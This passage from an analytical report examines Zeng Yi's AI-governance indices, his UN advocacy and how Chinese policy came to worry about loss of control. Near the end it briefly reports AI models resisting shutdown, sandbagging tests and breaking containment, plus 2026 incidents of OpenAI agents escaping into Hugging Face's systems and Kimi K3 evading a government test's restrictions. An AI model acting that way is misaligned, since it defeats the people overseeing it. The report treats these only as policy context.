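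The scoring rules in the same report contradict this. They list the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 because it has a comprehensive AI law in force and others in development. Either the team changed the score without updating the rules, or the United States kept its full marks and the explanation is wrong.

Even if the score did fall from 100 to 50, the total would drop by only about 0.6 points, or 50 / (3 × 7 × 4), because the legislation dimension has three indicators, the instruments pillar has seven dimensions and the index has four pillars. The United States led China by 3.8 points in 2024, and losing every point for legislation would have lowered its total by just 3.6, though this comparison is rough because the scale changed between editions. China was still drafting its own comprehensive law, and drafting scores 50 under the rules, so the repeal would have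 brought the two countries level on this indicator.

The repeal could have mattered more if the United States also lost its marks in a dimension with a single indicator, such as impact assessment, but Zeng and colleagues do not mention any such change. The swap more likely came from changes to the index itself. The team added 26 countries and nine indicators, and replaced many of its data sources. Two of the new indicators measure public trust in AI and expectations of it, on which people in China are among the most positive and Americans among the more cautious. Recalculating the 2024 scores under the 2025 rules would show how much of the swap came from the method, but Zeng and colleagues do not report doing this.

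### State funding and rival rankings

A Chinese government science and technology programme funded both editions, and Beijing's science and technology commission helped pay for the second. Zeng, who leads the project, sits on national committees on AI governance and ethics. The team is therefore ranking a government that funds it and takes its leader's advice. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not show that anyone adjusted the results.

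There is some evidence against crude bias. The first edition, which had the same national funding, ranked the United States first. Many of the figures come from outside sources such as the World Bank, the OECD and Stanford University, and the team kept measures of general government quality on which China scores relatively poorly. Bias could more easily enter through the choice of indicators and the policy checklist, which the team fills in from its own reading of public documents. In 2024 it had used a survey with help from local experts, which provided more of an outside check.

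Fudan's 2026 index shows that a Chinese institution does not necessarily put China first. It opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping and presents China's results as a model of balanced development, yet it gives the United States 77.5 points and China 71.4. Like the AGILE Index, it covers 40 countries and has four equally weighted parts, here capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. The order of the two countries depends heavily on what the designers count. Capability again has a large effect, accounting for at least 4.5 of the 6.1 points by which the United States leads. On responsibility, the part closest to governance in the ordinary sense, France comes first with 79.7, while China has 78.0 and the United States 77.2. The inclusiveness scores reward open models and aid to poorer countries, and there China leads the United States by almost 15 points.

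The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) starts from human rights instead of technological development. Its researchers look for adopted laws and policies, early government initiatives, and the work of civil society groups, including lawsuits and monitoring. The AGILE Index has no indicator for civil society, although both projects draw on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. In their methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), the researchers say they do not assess whether governance measures achieve their aims. They also had independent statisticians examine the index and test its robustness. Zeng and colleagues describe no comparable audit, and one might have caught the contradiction over the American score.

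### The Global Index for AI Safety

In February 2025, Zeng's team published the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which applies the AGILE framework to a narrower subject, how ready 40 countries are for the dangers of AI. It drops the development pillar. Its six pillars cover the governance environment (cybersecurity and AI incidents), national safety institutions, laws and technical frameworks, safety research, international participation, and preparation for existential risk. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain with 74.6, China with 72.7 and South Korea with 70.3. Only 12 countries scored at least 40, and Peru came last with 15.8.

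Nine of the countries had set up or designated a national AI safety body. For China, Zeng's team listed the "China AI Development and Safety Network" and dated it to September 2024, the month Zeng gave a speech about a network with almost the same name. The team therefore gave China credit for something Zeng had promoted. Other scorers might well have done the same once CnAISDA launched, but the case for outside review is stronger for this indicator than for most.

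Seventeen countries had some law, policy or technical framework related to AI safety, and nine had both laws and frameworks. Most of the laws dealt mainly with cybersecurity and information security. China and the United States each produced about 28% of the safety papers from the 40 countries. Singapore devoted the largest share of its own AI research to safety, at 9.1%. The team measured international participation by counting how many of ten declarations, meetings and open letters a country or its experts took part in. The United States was represented in all ten, China in seven, and five countries in none.

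The lowest results were for existential risk. A government strategy for this risk makes up 60% of the pillar, and Zeng's team found that none of the 40 governments had one. If the six pillars count equally, as pillars do in the AGILE Index, every country lost ten points for this. The team does not specify what a strategy must contain, so it is hard to tell how close any government came to having one.

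The other 40% comes from the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave AI companies for their existential safety strategies in 2024. Anthropic got the best grade, a D+. Google DeepMind, which the team counted as British, got a D, and China's Zhipu AI got an F. Only the United States, Britain and China had a graded company. The team does not explain how it scored the other 37 countries on this measure, and many of them have no company building the kind of AI that the grades are about.

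## Zeng's international advocacy and its influence

Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first debate on AI. Britain chaired the meeting, and the other invited expert was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The official record, *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023), gives Zeng's affiliation as CASIA rather than CLAI, and he presented his remarks as a personal view.

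### The Security Council briefing

Zeng began with useful applications of AI. He complained that most projects using AI for the UN's development goals are about education and health care, and very few are about biodiversity, climate or peace. He wanted governments to use AI to detect disinformation and defend networks, instead of spreading falsehoods and attacking networks.

He then argued that nobody should trust current AI as a responsible agent in human decisions, because it processes information without understanding it. AI should therefore not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries. He also objected to chatbots that write "I think", since the model has no "I". Two years later his team proposed building AI with a sense of self. If that worked, his 2023 reason for keeping decisions in human hands would be much weaker. By 2026 he was giving a different reason,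 that no AI can ever be completely safe, which would still apply to an AI with a sense of self.

Zeng told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI could cause human extinction. In the near term, he said, people have no way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, and a system that did so would not know what humans, life or death are. In the long term, he argued, nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades. Clark, who did not mention extinction, spoke about misuse, unpredictable behaviour and the power of a few companies, and asked governments to invest in testing.

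Zeng identified a missing safeguard but did not show how likely a disaster is. The near-term half of his argument is weaker because he did not explain how a system without understanding would go from manipulating people to wiping them out. His closest example was diplomacy, where he thought automated negotiation could amplify deception and distrust to the point of catastrophe.

Zeng demanded that humans control all AI-enabled weapons, without being so overloaded with information that they cannot exercise that control, and that they always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. He suggested a Security Council working group on AI because, he argued, experts could reach agreement more easily than governments and then advise governments. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in a global framework for developing and governing AI. Brazil's representative thought the General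 Assembly, where every country has a seat, was a better place for the long-term discussion, and warned against treating AI mainly as a security problem.

### Where Zeng and Chinese diplomats differ

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke at the same meeting.

| Issue | Zeng | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | Central role in setting up a framework | Central coordinating role |
| Loss of control | AI could cause human extinction | Keep risks within human control and keep the ability to pause AI |
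| Nuclear weapons | Humans make the final decision | Not mentioned |
| Security Council | Set up a working group | Study AI's effects on conflict |
| Restrictions on technology | Not mentioned | Opposes "exclusive clubs" and technological barriers |

Zhang took loss of control seriously and compared AI to a runaway horse. But he singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as the threat to peace, and he did not mention superintelligence. He also wanted each country to be free to govern AI according to its own conditions.

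Zeng moved closer to the official line in a speech on 13 September 2024 to a seminar of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. He criticised "small yard and high fence", the American shorthand for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, as a sign that global governance was not inclusive. He called for a framework with the UN as its "main channel", and praised a General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, which China had led and more than 140 countries had supported.

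In the speech, Zeng also asked for more research into how models compute, so that engineers could anticipate failures and build safeguards in advance. He thought that people managing AI risk mostly reacted to known problems. He said China would need safety laboratories, evaluation centres and a cooperation network. He was partly making the case for his own institute, Beijing-AISI, which was then ten days old.

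Even in this more diplomatic speech, he asked countries to prepare together for existential risks. Chinese diplomats could endorse nearly everything else in it.

### Open letters and warnings since 2023

Zeng has also supported appeals from American non-profits. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo by MIRI, a US research group that warns about superintelligence, records that he signed two in 2023. In March he signed the pause letter, which asked companies to stop some of their work and was the subject of his team's second survey. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but commits its signatories to very little. The memo does not list him as a signatory of either of two 2025 appeals, one against superintelligence and one for international red lines,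 and it is unconfirmed whether he signed them.

Zeng kept making the same case in 2026, to audiences in China and the United States. In January, the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In April, he joined a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders and said there was no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

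At the World Peace Forum in July 2026, Zeng repeated his Security Council warning about extinction almost word for word and added a concern about AI agents. He said it would be a social disaster if humans lost control of their own conduct, beginning with agents, and that they would lose control once they wanted to give up responsibility. 观察者网 introduced him there as a chair professor at Renmin University, so he held that post by then.

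### The UN and military AI

At the 2023 Security Council meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres said he was setting up an advisory body on AI. Zeng became one of its 39 members. The body published an interim and a final report, both called *Governing AI for Humanity*, but it is not known which of the reports' recommendations, if any, came from him.

The General Assembly has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Zeng's connection to the panel appears indirect. He served on the advisory body that proposed it, and a report he co-led in 2025 suggests the panel lead a worldwide effort to explain AI to the public. There is no evidence that he is a member.

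Military AI is a larger part of Zeng's work than CLAI's publications suggest. He is a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), according to a biography published by HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. The biography also lists a senior fellowship at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and a Defense AI and Arms Control Network that he founded.

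One of the commission's five core recommendations in 2025 was a legally binding agreement that humans keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Zeng had earlier made a similar request to the Security Council, without specifying a binding agreement. But he was one of many people asking for human control of nuclear weapons. Guterres had urged it at the same meeting, and Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed on the principle in November 2024.

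### The World Internet Conference report of 2025

Zeng's most detailed proposals are in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, the December 2025 report from the World Internet Conference programme he leads with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The writing group came from Zeng's institutions, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Conference. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the Chinese AI company MiniMax, but no American AI developer.

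Zeng, Wang and colleagues want the General Assembly to give a new platform a mandate to coordinate AI safety. It would set standards and have some power to oversee countries, which could accept binding duties through conventions. Against the most serious risks, they propose four measures:

- Countries would agree to prevent AI from escaping human control, and would set requirements for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work.
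- A monitoring system open to all countries would run joint tests of the most advanced models and report dangerous capabilities.
- International rules would cover the resources needed to build AI, including computing power, data and open-source algorithms.
- In an emergency, countries could act together to suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, or stop a deployment.

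The emergency measure is the closest of Zeng's institutional proposals to the pause he supported in 2023, but it would begin only after someone identified a catastrophic risk. It is modeled on the World Health Organization's emergency committee, which gives advice that the WHO cannot force governments to follow. A similar body for AI could recommend that a company stop training a model, but the company's government would have to enforce that.

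The proposal for shared rules on computing power faces a related problem. The same report criticises export controls and "technological blockades" and calls for fairer access to chips. American officials use those controls to slow Chinese AI development, and shared rules would require them to give up some of that power to a system in which China had a say.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that international negotiations take years, while AI changes within months or even weeks. They suggest keeping up through regular reviews of safety standards and joint tests. These could begin without a treaty and look much more achievable than the new UN platform.

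### Official concern about loss of control

Chinese policy documents have moved closer to Zeng's warnings since 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the change through successive editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidelines that the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees. The September 2024 edition said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The next edition, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to threats to human survival.

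The standards committee TC260 published the third edition, Framework 3.0, in September 2026. The committee wrote that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend" that included recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. According to MIRI, the committee also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of models, and discussed industry reports of AI resisting shutdown, deliberately doing badly on tests and breaking out of containment. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) also highlights the passage on self-acceleration.

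The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, was blunter in November. It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post also noted that some readers might take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article did not call for slowing AI development.

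Some of this concern now appears in rules for developers. Under joint guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The requirement for user control is close to what Zeng had been asking for since 2023.

### Did Zeng change Chinese policy?

Singer and colleagues make the most detailed case that scientists helped change policy, using dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese-language documents. In their account, a small group of Chinese scientists began worrying about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s. Some of them signed international statements and took part in foreign meetings, which made the subject more respectable at home. When Britain and the United States founded safety institutes, the group used the opportunity to push for a Chinese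 counterpart, which became CnAISDA. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary cited "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems. Singer and colleagues thought the group might be influencing China's leaders.

They suspected, however, that the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a voice abroad, and in mid-2025 they found that the network had not yet produced substantial safety policy at home. Their evidence also concerns a group that included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, who were both at least as well placed as Zeng to reach senior officials. MIRI's memo adds statements of concern from Chinese leaders and scientists but does not trace how one led to another.

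Zeng's clearest route into policy is his seat on the national AI governance committee, which Xue chaired. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and Xi used nearly the same words at the World AI Conference in July 2026. But there is no record of who drafted the committee's phrase, and many governments and scientists have used similar ones.

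Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that Chinese experts can offer advice within boundaries the state sets, but cannot build independent pressure on it as researchers, courts and campaigners can in the United States. Wang adds that ideological control and the security of the regime are at the core of Beijing's idea of AI safety. This would give reason to expect Zeng's influence to be limited, since officials could adopt his warnings when they are useful and ignore them when they conflict with economic growth. Wang does not discuss Zeng. Zeng has been able to talk about extinction in public for years, so the subject is evidently within the state's boundaries.

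Reporting from September 2026 also suggests that his alarm is unusual in government. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. According to Thorbecke, Beijing dismissed some foreign warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Zeng had signed one of the best-known such calls. Some Chinese AI companies are openly pursuing the self-improvement that TC260 warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs reported.

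Since Framework 3.0 and the *Qiushi* article, extinction risk no longer seems marginal in official language. It still seems to be a low priority for the government, because officials have added safeguards without asking companies to slow down.

Framework 3.0 does not show that Zeng caused TC260's concern about losing control of AI, because TC260 had more immediate reasons to worry. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test. Zeng had warned about loss of control long before these incidents, and he may have helped officials take them seriously. But the parts of the framework that MIRI and the press have described are about keeping AI under control, a goal he shares with many other scientists. They do not include his more unusual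 ideas, such as giving superintelligence rights or asking humans to change their values to live alongside it.
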